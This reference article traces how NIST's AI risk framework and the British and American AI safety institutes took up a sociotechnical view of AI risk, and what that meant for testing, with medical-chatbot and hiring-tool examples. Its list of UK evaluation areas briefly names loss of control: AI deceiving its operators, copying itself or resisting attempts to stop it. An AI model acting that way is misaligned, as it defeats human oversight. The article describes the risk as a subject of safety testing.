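# The sociotechnical view of AI risk in official frameworks and government institutes, and its effect on testing

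## What a sociotechnical view of AI risk asks of a tester

A sociotechnical system is one whose behaviour and effects depend on both the technology and the people, organisations and rules around it. The term comes from workplace studies. Around 1950, researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London studied British coal mines where new machinery had broken up the small crews that miners relied on, and where output was lower than expected. They concluded that managers had to design the equipment and the organisation of work together.

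Since 2022, governments and their advisers have applied the term, or the idea behind it, to artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce, wrote it into a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. From 2023, Britain, the United States and several other countries founded AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published its first full edition in January 2025.

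Most AI testing is model-centric. The tester gives a model fixed inputs and scores its outputs, without involving users or the setting where the model will be used. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are quick and fairly cheap to run, and anyone can use them to compare models. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) repeats NIST's definition of risk as a composite of an event's probability and the seriousness of its consequences. Both depend on who uses the model, for what, and what happens next, but a benchmark score describes only the model.

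### Three layers of evaluation

The best-known attempt to turn the sociotechnical view into a testing programme came from Google DeepMind. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) takes its argument from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials used to examine each component of a plant, list the ways it could fail, and judge the whole plant by those checks. This method works in a closed process but works badly where software and people interact freely, because the interaction can cause an accident even when no single part has failed. The paper proposes three layers of evaluation, each of which takes in more of the context.

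- **Capability.** The tester examines the system and its technical parts: outputs, training data, filters. Benchmarks belong here, and so does most red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system break its rules.
- **Human interaction.** The tester studies what happens to people who use the system, and how well person and system perform together. This always takes human participants, in an experiment, a user study or the monitoring of real use.
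- **Systemic impact.** The tester looks at the institution, economy or environment around the system, through pilot projects, impact assessments or forecasts. (Both the International AI Safety Report and EU law also speak of "systemic risk", each with a meaning of its own.)

In the case of false information, a capability test can show how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether readers believe the errors depends on the product and its audience, and whether public trust in the news suffers depends on factors such as whether there are working fact-checkers. The layers have no fixed order, and they overlap. Red teaming, for instance, can also show how hard it would be for an ill-intentioned user to misuse the model, which belongs to the interaction layer.

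Weidinger and colleagues also give model developers the main responsibility for capability tests. They consider companies that build applications best placed to study their users, and governments and other outside parties often best placed to assess systemic impact. The team collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability and few covered the other two layers, so public bodies had hardly any tools for assessing systemic impact.

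Capability testing is still necessary. A model that cannot produce a piece of dangerous information will not teach it to anyone in any setting, and a capability test alone can sometimes establish this. Later work has also used the scheme. Schwartz and colleagues cited it when they planned a NIST pilot to study "the combined system of models and people", and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among data labelers, restates it layer by layer.

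### One medical chatbot, three kinds of test

Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. Researchers have tested such products at all three layers, and the results do not fully agree.

A capability test can be done without patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports one run within days of OpenAI launching ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. The researchers used 60 written cases, for which three doctors had set the right level of urgency, from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department. They ran each case in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles to care, or having a relative play down the symptoms, and collected the resulting 960 responses in three days. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the chatbot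 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

The 52% comes from four cases, though, all versions of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

A capability score also depends partly on the format of the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people usually consult a chatbot at home. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried other formats on OpenAI's general models and on other companies' models. On an asthma case of their own, three models each recommended emergency care in all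 25 free-text answers, but picked the emergency letter only 4, 6 and 0 times out of 25. The original emergency cases showed the opposite effect. Six models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses under the original format and in 50% when they answered freely. All of those free-text failures were advice to seek care the same day, an option missing from the scoring scale. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not show that it triages safely.

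Adding people to a test changes the results more. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios to treat as their own. Some had help from a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Everyone had to say what care they needed and which conditions they thought they might have.

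Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, less often than the control group. They were also no better than the control group at choosing what care to seek. Knowledge was lost in the conversations between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often didn't pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words; the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

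Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, fairly compares this to a drug that works in a test tube and fails in a patient. The study also tested the obvious shortcuts. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how people fared with the same model. Using a second model to play the patient did not help much either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

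A study like this has limits. Nobody in it was ill or frightened, and it ended at the decision, before any care took place. It was also slow. Data collection took eight weeks in the autumn of 2024, and the paper came out in February 2026, after developers had replaced all three models with stronger ones. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would narrow or widen the gap. A different product can also give a different result. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which a platform built for assessing symptoms left patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of care.

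At the systemic layer, the object of study is the health service. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a public hospital in Sichuan, China, for a month in the summer of 2025. They offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who had booked online with participating doctors, then tracked 11,666 visits in the hospital's records. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but among patients with access, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell 4.6 percentage points from a base of 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change.

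The conversation logs contain a possible explanation. The chatbot added a warning 88% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time when it mentioned them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, which is plausible, though the experiment could not test it directly. A doctor grading the replies one at a time might well have passed nearly all of them. The bias toward tests and away from antibiotics becomes visible only in its effect on care across thousands of visits.

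This test also leaves a lot unmeasured. The records show what doctors ordered but little about whether patients got healthier, and Chen and colleagues decline to judge whether the change was for the better. They found no sign that doctors treated their other patients differently, but chatbot users made up under 9% of the visits in the trial, and the results may differ in a hospital where most patients arrive with AI advice. Evidence on a national scale takes even longer to gather. England put its NHS 111 triage service online in 2017, and *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First*, an interview study from after the pandemic, still found little definitive evidence that telephone and online triage helps manage demand.

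### Five levels of adoption

An institution can take up the sociotechnical view without running any test of this kind. This reference distinguishes these cases with its own five-level scale, which no official body has adopted.

| Level | What the institution does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Describes AI as sociotechnical, or states that risk depends on use | The text of a framework, report or law |
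| Recommendation or duty | Advises or obliges someone to examine use and context | A clause that names who should act and how; for a duty, also a penalty or approval tied to it |
| Staff and budget | Pays people to do the work | Job postings, team lists, grants, budget lines |
| Test method | Runs tests that include people or a place of use | A protocol and results, with the number of participants, their task and the measure |
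| Decision | Changes a release, purchase, safeguard or rule because of a result | A dated record linking the decision to the test, ideally with a threshold set beforehand |

The levels need not come in this order, since a research team can run a user study that no rule required. At the method level, a thousand prompts about race, elections or medicine are still model-centric testing if nobody uses the system in the test. The decision level is the hardest to establish, because institutions seldom publish their reasons and might have decided the same way without the test. A missing record therefore doesn't settle whether the test affected the decision.

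Weidinger and colleagues came close to such a scale when they named four conditions for evaluation to matter: tests must exist, testers must run them regularly, the results must have consequences, and the practice must become more standardised and independent. They also remarked that an organisation first shows how important it considers safety evaluation by the resources it spends on it. Their conditions describe a practice that already works well. The five levels are meant to cover the earlier stages too, including the one where an institution has changed only its vocabulary.

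There are good reasons for vocabulary to change before the tests do. A legislator cannot sensibly require a test that nobody has designed, and an official who wants money for user studies needs a text to cite. The tests also take a kind of organisation that many AI teams lack. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors to write and check the scenarios, approval from an ethics committee, three pilot studies and a platform that could log every conversation. Participants' fees were hardly the obstacle, at £2.25 each and about £3,000 in all.

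An organisation can also adopt the language its critics or regulators expect and carry on working as before, which sociologists of organisations call decoupling. A new paragraph in a policy document satisfies many readers, and few of them will ask to see a testing protocol. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) describe a possible case in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They note that Microsoft and Google DeepMind have both acknowledged in their own documents that AI is a sociotechnical system, but they describe pre-release risk assessments as still "heavily and narrowly reliant on model evaluations". In 2025, the companies may not yet have changed their testing, or they may have adopted the language instead of changing it. The documents alone cannot show which, but later spending and tests can, provided that nobody has just relabelled the old ones. For example, a company that already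 employs red teamers can count them as its human participants, although their task is to break the system and they may have nothing in common with the people who will rely on it.

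## 2022–2024: NIST writes the idea into its risk framework

NIST first applied the sociotechnical view at length to bias, in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270), which it published on 15 March 2022. NIST considered the statistical definition of bias too narrow to cover the risks. Under that definition, a system is biased when its errors lean consistently in one direction. In its announcement, the agency recommended looking beyond training data and algorithms for the sources of bias, to the society that shapes how people develop the technology.

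NIST sorted these sources of bias into three groups, all of which can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Statistical and computational bias often starts with an unrepresentative sample. Systemic bias lies in the rules and habits of institutions, and human bias lies in how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information.

Later that year, the ACLU (2022), an American civil liberties organisation, described to NIST a case that illustrates the difference. Some US hospitals used an algorithm to pick out patients who needed extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of illness. Black patients had less money for care and less access to it, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the hospitals underestimated their needs. A tester who compared predicted spending with actual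 spending might have found little wrong, because the harm came from unequal access to care and the decision to use cost as a stand-in for need.

According to FedScoop, a news site on government technology, this was the first document in which NIST consistently treated AI systems as sociotechnical. Its stated aim, as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), was to provide "a first step on the roadmap" towards detailed guidance. The document's first author, Reva Schwartz, was later first author of the plan for NIST's ARIA pilot.

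### Two drafts and a final text

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risk. NIST released a first draft on 17 March 2022, two days after the bias publication, a second on 18 August, and version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. It held workshops and invited public comments during the drafting. The changes between versions show how much of the sociotechnical idea NIST adopted.

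NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework: Initial Draft* (2022) applied the sociotechnical view to only some characteristics of AI systems. It listed accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience as "technical characteristics", and safety, privacy, explainability, interpretability and the management of bias as "socio-technical characteristics". It treated fairness, accountability and transparency as guiding principles. The legal blog Inside Privacy explained that designers controlled the technical characteristics directly and could generally measure them with statistics, while the socio-technical ones needed human judgment. Under this scheme, an engineer could establish a system's accuracy without asking who would use it.

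NIST dropped the split in August. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature" and treats every characteristic of a trustworthy system, including accuracy, as socio-technical too. It also contains the definition of risk given earlier, a "composite measure" of probability and consequences.

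Some of the edits bear directly on testing. In *AI Risk Management Framework: Second Draft* (August 2022), NIST called for accuracy figures to come with clearly defined test sets, and added a warning that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in the real world. The final text, published in January 2023, also calls for test sets to be realistic and to represent the conditions of expected use. It adds that anyone who assesses a system meant to support or replace human work needs a human baseline, a measure of how well people do that work without the system.

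Other changes made the text less demanding. The March draft had a section on risk thresholds, which NIST defined as values that trigger a response, such as a review. Chris McClean, who commented for the consultancy Avanade, gave the example of a company worried that its chatbot angers customers. It could count how many customers ask for a human each day and start a review when the number reaches 20. In August, NIST replaced this section with one on risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in pursuit of its goals. NIST also removed a sentence about cases where the question is whether to build or deploy a system "at all".

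NIST had never offered to set the thresholds itself, even in March, but it had considered a way of grading organisations. Its concept paper of December 2021 included "tiers", which organisations use in NIST's older cybersecurity framework to describe how rigorous their risk management is. NIST left the tiers out of the March draft, with a note that it might add them if people found them helpful, but it never did.

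In the August draft, NIST wrote that AI systems "are not inherently bad or risky" and that context often determines whether harm occurs. McClean objected that a system trained on harmful data could be bad in any context. NIST left the sentence out of the final version, which kept the framework from taking the sociotechnical view too far.

### Four functions, 72 outcomes

The second half of the framework, which NIST also publishes online as the *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions.

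- **Govern** covers the organisation itself: its policies, training, lines of responsibility and attitude to risk. It runs through the other three.
- **Map** establishes what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. At the end of it, the organisation should know enough for an initial decision on whether to go ahead.
- **Measure** covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards, with numbers, qualitative methods or both.
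- **Manage** is where the organisation acts on what it has learned. It may fix a problem, accept it, pass the risk to someone else or withdraw the system.

Under these functions NIST lists 72 subcategories, each worded as an outcome the organisation has reached, but it seldom specifies how to reach them. An online companion, the Playbook, provides some of this guidance through suggested actions and references for each subcategory, and is also voluntary. In the draft Playbook, for example, NIST advised organisations to consider solutions without AI before they start designing a system.

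Many of the framework's 72 subcategories would suit any well-run software project. Examples include making sure staff know their responsibilities and keeping track of legal requirements. The sociotechnical view makes a practical difference in a smaller group of subcategories, mostly under Map and Measure.

### A hiring tool under the framework

Suppose a retail chain wants software that ranks job applications so that store managers can invite the top applicants to interview. The vendor can easily build a benchmark for this tool without involving any managers or applicants. The vendor takes a few thousand old applications, hides the decisions that managers made at the time, and counts how often the software's output matches them. It can also compare the scores of men and women.

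A retailer that followed the framework in earnest would do considerably more.

| Subcategory | Outcome NIST describes | What the retailer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | A record of the purpose, users, setting and relevant laws | Note that busy store managers, and not trained recruiters, will read the ranking |
| Map 5.1 | An estimate of how likely and how large each impact is | Study earlier failures of hiring software, and ask disability groups how it might treat gaps in a career |
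| Measure 1.1 | Metrics for the mapped risks, and a record of risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure | State that nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed in the job |
| Measure 1.3 | Assessment by people other than the front-line developers | Bring in an independent assessor, and consult job seekers |
| Measure 2.3 | Evidence of performance in conditions similar to deployment | Have managers shortlist for trial vacancies with and without the ranking, under their usual workload |
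| Measure 2.5 | Evidence that the system is valid and reliable, with its limits | Check whether a tool built on office applications works for shop jobs |
| Measure 3.3 | A way for users and affected people to report problems and appeal | Let rejected applicants request a human review, and count how often it changes the result |
| Manage 1.1 and 2.1 | A decision on whether to proceed, with alternatives to AI taken into account | Compare the tool with a short questionnaire before deciding |

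The retailer's search for earlier failures would soon turn up Amazon, which scrapped a hiring program that was inefficient and biased against women. The ACLU cited the case in its comments to NIST. The retailer would then have reason to ask how its own managers had made the hiring decisions in its data. The benchmark counts those decisions as correct, so if managers used to pass over older applicants, a tool that does the same would get a perfect score.

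Measure 1.1 matters here because the missing information is easy to overlook. The retailer can see how the people it hired turned out, but it has no such record for anyone it rejected, so it can't calculate how many good applicants the tool would miss. Documenting this gap makes it harder for someone in the company to present the benchmark score as proof that the tool finds the best people, though it doesn't solve the problem.

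The trial with store managers would also measure how people use the ranking, which the benchmark leaves out. Managers might follow it blindly, ignore it, or overrule it in ways that help or harm particular groups. NIST suggests collecting data on how often people overrule a system and why. Overruling can be beneficial. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff used an algorithm when deciding which calls to investigate. Research cited by the ACLU found that the staff sometimes reduced racial disparities that strictly following the algorithm would have produced, an effect that a test of the algorithm alone would have missed.

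However, the retailer could also follow the same subcategories with little effort. For Measure 2.3, it could run the software on last month's applications and argue that these are close to real conditions, because the wording does not require anyone to use the system during the test. Measure 2.2 sets standards for evaluations with human subjects, including that they represent the relevant population, but does not call for any such evaluation. Under Measure 1.3, organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance may decide that it need not consult anyone. NIST also lets users choose which subcategories to apply, so a retailer that ran only the benchmark could truthfully claim to use the framework.

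### The ACLU's objections and the final text

The ACLU commented on the second draft on 29 September 2022, the last day for responses. It approved of much of the draft but thought NIST had paid too little attention to power and money.

The ACLU's most practical complaint was about how organisations decide whether to build a system at all. The draft already mentioned "go/no-go" decisions, but the ACLU thought it still made abandoning a system look like a drastic step, when this can be the routine result of finding that the system costs too much or that a simpler method works as well. It gave the example of software that detects fraudulent benefit claims. A government could spend millions building the software and millions more auditing it, then have to compensate people whose benefits it had wrongly stopped, when paying a few more claims might be cheaper. The ACLU wanted organisations to record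 the alternatives they had considered and to announce in advance the conditions under which they would abandon the project.

NIST adopted some of this. The final text has a subcategory on phasing out AI systems safely, Govern 1.7, that the August version of Govern lacked. Manage 2.1 refers to "non-AI alternative systems". The ACLU's comments may have contributed to these changes, though other commenters could have asked for the same things. NIST did not adopt the idea of announcing stopping conditions in advance, which would have given outsiders something to check. It also kept the word "pro-innovation", which it had added to the description of the framework in August. The ACLU feared readers would take the word as a preference for high-tech solutions.

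The ACLU and NIST agreed that the framework alone would not give companies the right incentives. The ACLU called it unrealistic to expect a voluntary document to make a company give up profit from a tool it had already invested in. Without a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party, it argued, companies would keep putting profit first and leaving others to bear the harm. NIST had admitted in the August draft that use of the framework alone would not "provide the appropriate incentives", and it kept that passage in the final text. As a measurement agency, NIST could hardly create a regulator itself, so the framework depends on pressure from elsewhere.

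The ACLU also objected to the "important consultative role" that NIST had given affected people in August. It wanted them among the decision-makers, with a say in which risks an organisation measures. The final version drops the word "consultative" but leaves their position much the same, as a separate audience that "informs the primary audience". An appendix lists members of affected communities among the people who may help design a system, but it omits the low-paid workers who label training data, whom the ACLU had wanted NIST to recognise.

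NIST made its clearest concessions on the limits of technical methods. In the August draft, NIST claimed that organisations often use AI to make decisions "fairer and more impartial" because it processes information more quickly and consistently than people. The ACLU pointed out that this contradicted the draft's own warning against assuming that AI works well everywhere. NIST removed the claim and kept the warning. The ACLU also asked what "computational bias" meant in a subcategory of Measure, because nobody can assess discrimination by computation alone. The final version of that subcategory, Measure 2.11, refers only to fairness and bias.

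The ACLU also wanted organisations to keep measuring the environment in which a system is used, as well as the system itself. Conditions can change after a realistic test, as they did for many predictive models when the pandemic altered how people shopped and travelled. The final framework has organisations compare intended with actual performance and collect field data. This could reveal such a change, but only through its effects on the system.

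### The Generative AI Profile

NIST had designed the framework to cover all kinds of AI and planned to add "profiles" for particular sectors and technologies. Its slides mention lending and criminal justice as examples. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, became urgent. President Biden asked for one in an executive order in October 2023, and NIST published it in July 2024.

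NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests a little over 200 actions, each linked to a subcategory of the framework. Some of the risks, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, start with what a model can produce. Another, "human-AI configuration", includes people relying on a system too much, distrusting it without good reason or becoming emotionally attached to it. A tester can't establish how common these reactions are from model outputs alone.

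The profile is also more direct than the framework about the weaknesses of existing tests. NIST warns that the tests developers run before release may be inadequate or may not match the setting where the system is used. For instance, a good score on a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a system is reliable in that profession. The trial of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues later confirmed this.

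As a partial remedy, NIST recommends field testing, in which testers study how people use and understand AI-generated information and what they do afterwards, if possible in randomised experiments. NIST also suggests collecting structured feedback from the public and having ordinary people as well as experts do red teaming. This goes further than Measure 2.3, because the retailer that reran old applications could claim to have tested in realistic conditions without having done a field test.

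The profile also links testing more closely to decisions. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds, check them before approving a release, and plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. It supplies no figures, so each developer chooses its own thresholds. It also does not specify how many people a field test needs or what they should do in it. Many of the other suggested actions, such as tracking where content came from, need no test participants, and a company free to choose may well start with those.

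### What a voluntary text can compel

The framework does not require anyone to do anything by itself. It counts as a recommendation on the scale of adoption in the previous section, and it is not aimed at any one group, since NIST makes developers, deployers and others share responsibility for the result. It also sets no pass mark, because NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to laws and industry rules or, where these don't set one, to the organisation.

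Not setting limits is a defensible choice for a document meant to cover every use of AI. An error rate that hardly matters in video compression could ruin lives in child protection, and NIST would have had to write hundreds of separate limits, many without good evidence. But the choice has a considerable drawback. If two retailers run the full trial with store managers and both find that the tool pushes qualified applicants with career gaps down the list, one can cancel the purchase while the other accepts the risk, records its reasons and goes ahead, and both will have followed the framework.

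A voluntary framework can gain force when others adopt it. In *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022), the law firm Faegre Drinker noted that earlier NIST frameworks had been the basis for binding rules, including New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies. Large customers can also write a framework into their contracts. NIST helped connect its framework to certification by matching its subcategories to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor can certify a company against that standard, but the certificate covers the company's management processes and is little evidence of whether a particular hiring tool works.

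Anyone who makes the framework mandatory has to specify who must act, by when, what result is good enough and who checks, because NIST did not. A regulator that only required companies to "use the AI RMF" would mostly get paperwork. It could change what companies test by requiring a trial with real users under Measure 2.3 and setting a limit on errors.

The paperwork may also have some value, because a company that has written down a risk it did not measure will find it harder to plead ignorance if a court or regulator later sees the file. But the framework gives applicants and other outsiders no right to see it.

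In January 2023, NIST did not yet know whether the framework would make AI systems more trustworthy. It promised to work with others on ways to evaluate this and to formally review the framework by 2028. In July 2025, the White House ordered a revision for reasons unrelated to any such evaluation.

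## 2023–2025: Safety institutes are founded with societal impact in their remit

NIST's framework is voluntary, and the organisations that adopt it are responsible for testing. In November 2023, Britain and the United States founded institutes that would test advanced models themselves. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the British government had announced that April. NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and set up a consortium of outside organisations alongside it, according to *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024) by the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president.

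The British plan emphasised the sociotechnical view. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would do this by building "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding and governing the risks. DSIT defined "sociotechnical" as considering the technical and social sides of an issue and how they interact. One of its examples was AI that cheaply produces realistic fakes, which could lower people's trust in true information.

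DSIT expected the institute's early evaluations to cover four areas, in this order:

1. **Dual-use capabilities:** help with cybercrime, biological or chemical weapons, persuasion and large disinformation campaigns.
2. **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions.
3. **System safety and security:** how well safeguards withstand people who try to break them.
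4. **Loss of control:** a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to stop it.

Societal impacts came second on the list, although DSIT never described it as a ranking. DSIT planned to handle them differently, with the institute building on the work of outside bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The institute would also carry out some of the evaluations after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the systems. This was sensible because many effects on society appear only once a product is in wide use. But the leading companies had pledged access to their models, which does not in itself include records of how customers use them.

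DSIT also said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations could inform decisions by a company or a minister.

### From the founding paper to the first tests

In February 2024, the institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, called its first major project "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems". His *Third progress report* (2024) explained that this meant testing models before release for misuse, societal impacts, autonomous behaviour and weak safeguards. Hogarth was using the term broadly, since only the second of these areas was mainly about society. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the American research institute Data & Society, suggests that "sociotechnical" may be among the most misunderstood terms in AI policy.

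Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as research director in charge of the societal work. In the same report, he wrote that Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for auditing algorithms, would not continue in the research director role announced in October. The institute then had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Its main measure of staffing was the team's combined experience with frontier AI, which was 168 years. This total did not include experience in other fields, such as a sociologist's years of studying hospitals.

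Later that month, the institute described its societal work more narrowly than DSIT had. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI said it would study how interacting with AI affects people and which tasks they use it for, at work and in private. The description no longer mentioned democracy or trust in institutions. Summerfield's team would include behavioural and social scientists as well as engineers.

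The institute's published example of this work was about bias. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers, varied their sex or their parents' occupations, and had a model recommend a career as if it were the teenager's friend. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

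The researchers chose careers because the advice could plausibly affect a person's earnings, a more concrete harm than most bias benchmarks measure. But no teenagers took part, so the test was still model-centric and could not show whether anyone would follow the advice. UK AISI said it wanted to base such evaluations on realistic user behaviour and was developing user studies and the ethical oversight they require.

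These plans took time to carry out. In May 2024, when it had more than 30 technical researchers, UK AISI published results from tests on publicly available models. The tests, described in its *Fourth progress report*, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by UK AISI in October 2024, describes a three-tier testing scheme that helps explain the gap. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If the results are worrying or surprising, experts spend a week or two examining the model by hand. The top tier takes several weeks and can include uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without AI. The institute called the tiers a work in progress.

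The scheme works well for misuse, because testers can safely skip the expensive tests if a model has no information about a weapon. It works less well for harm that arises in ordinary use. An automated test of the medical chatbots that Bean and colleagues studied would probably have found nothing wrong, so nobody would have gone on to recruit the participants who revealed the problem.

The societal team's subjects were changing too. By October 2024 it was also studying whether AI could enable crime and destabilise society. In a review of its first year, UK AISI still included "impacts on society" among its sets of evaluations, but listed it last. By February 2025, its website listed misuse, autonomy and safeguards as the subjects of its model evaluations, and mentioned "societal resilience" separately, as a field of research.

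### The American institute starts with misuse

US AISI had a less explicit social remit. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises the institute's May 2024 strategy. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support organisations working on AI safety. Studies of users or workplaces would have fitted under these goals, but none of the goals mentions them.

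The institute's first guidelines were much more specific. The July 2024 draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advised developers on preventing people from deliberately using their models to cause harm. More than 70 experts commented on it. The second draft, released in January 2025, dealt with risks to public safety and national security, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The misuse guidelines were still the only document on the institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page that month.

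President Biden's executive order of October 2023 largely explains this choice. It directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines to help developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, conduct red teaming. NIST still addressed other harms in its Generative AI Profile, which appeared in the same month as the first misuse draft and gave advice on overreliance and field testing. But NIST produced the profile as a companion to its risk framework, while the new institute, the part of NIST with "AI safety" in its name, started with deliberate misuse.

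US AISI also had little money. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts its funding at $10 million for 2024/25, which depended on Congress from year to year. The British institute had an initial £100 million and a promise of continued annual funding until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. Neither figure is broken down by subject, so the share for societal work is unknown.

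### Calls for social scientists and studies of use

Several organisations tried to influence the institutes while they were still hiring. In February 2024, Data & Society urged NIST, in its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), to keep the sociotechnical approach of its framework when it turned to generative AI. Data & Society argued that benchmarks can compare systems but reveal little about whether a system suits its purpose, and it warned against relying on red teaming alone. It added that a good audit often depends less on technique than on who may audit whom, because an auditor hired by a customer still needs the developer to grant access.

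Data & Society and 20 other organisations, including the ACLU and several labour groups, then wrote to Raimondo. Some of them belonged to the US AISI consortium. In the *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, the organisations asked that US AISI address everyday automated decision systems as well as the most advanced models. They thought that testing before release, measuring impact and repairing harm are useful against both familiar and new risks. They also wanted a sociotechnical approach to security. Testing for technical flaws helps to prevent cyberattacks, they wrote, but how people behave around a system can matter at least as much.

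Oduro and Kneese (2024) focused mainly on staffing in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a Data & Society brief. They recommended that the US government advertise posts for people trained purely in the humanities or social sciences, without also requiring technical skills. Their best example came from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who had used official accident reports to analyse two crashes of self-driving test cars. Both cars had suitable safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. An inspection of the cars alone would have missed this. At a US AISI listening session in September 2024, academics and civil society leaders also asked for social scientists to be involved in model evaluation (Institute for Advanced Study, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders*, 2024).

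In Britain, the most detailed criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the bodies whose work DSIT had planned to build on. *Safety first?* (2024) drew on interviews with dozens of evaluators and other experts. It argued that testing a model such as GPT-4 shows very little about the safety of an app built on it, because small later changes can alter the model's behaviour and remove safeguards. The institute wanted UK AISI to work with the regulators of particular sectors and to test products where people use them, including how the products affect the people operating them. It suggested starting with tools the government was piloting itself, such as an assistant called Red Box.

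The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted the government to have legal powers to demand access and to block unsafe releases. It cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. It warned that effective oversight could cost more than £100 million a year.

UK AISI said in its published accounts of its priorities that it should do work others could not. DSIT had argued from the start that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. In October 2024, UK AISI said it chose areas with the greatest potential for harm, where government has special expertise and where it would not duplicate others' work.

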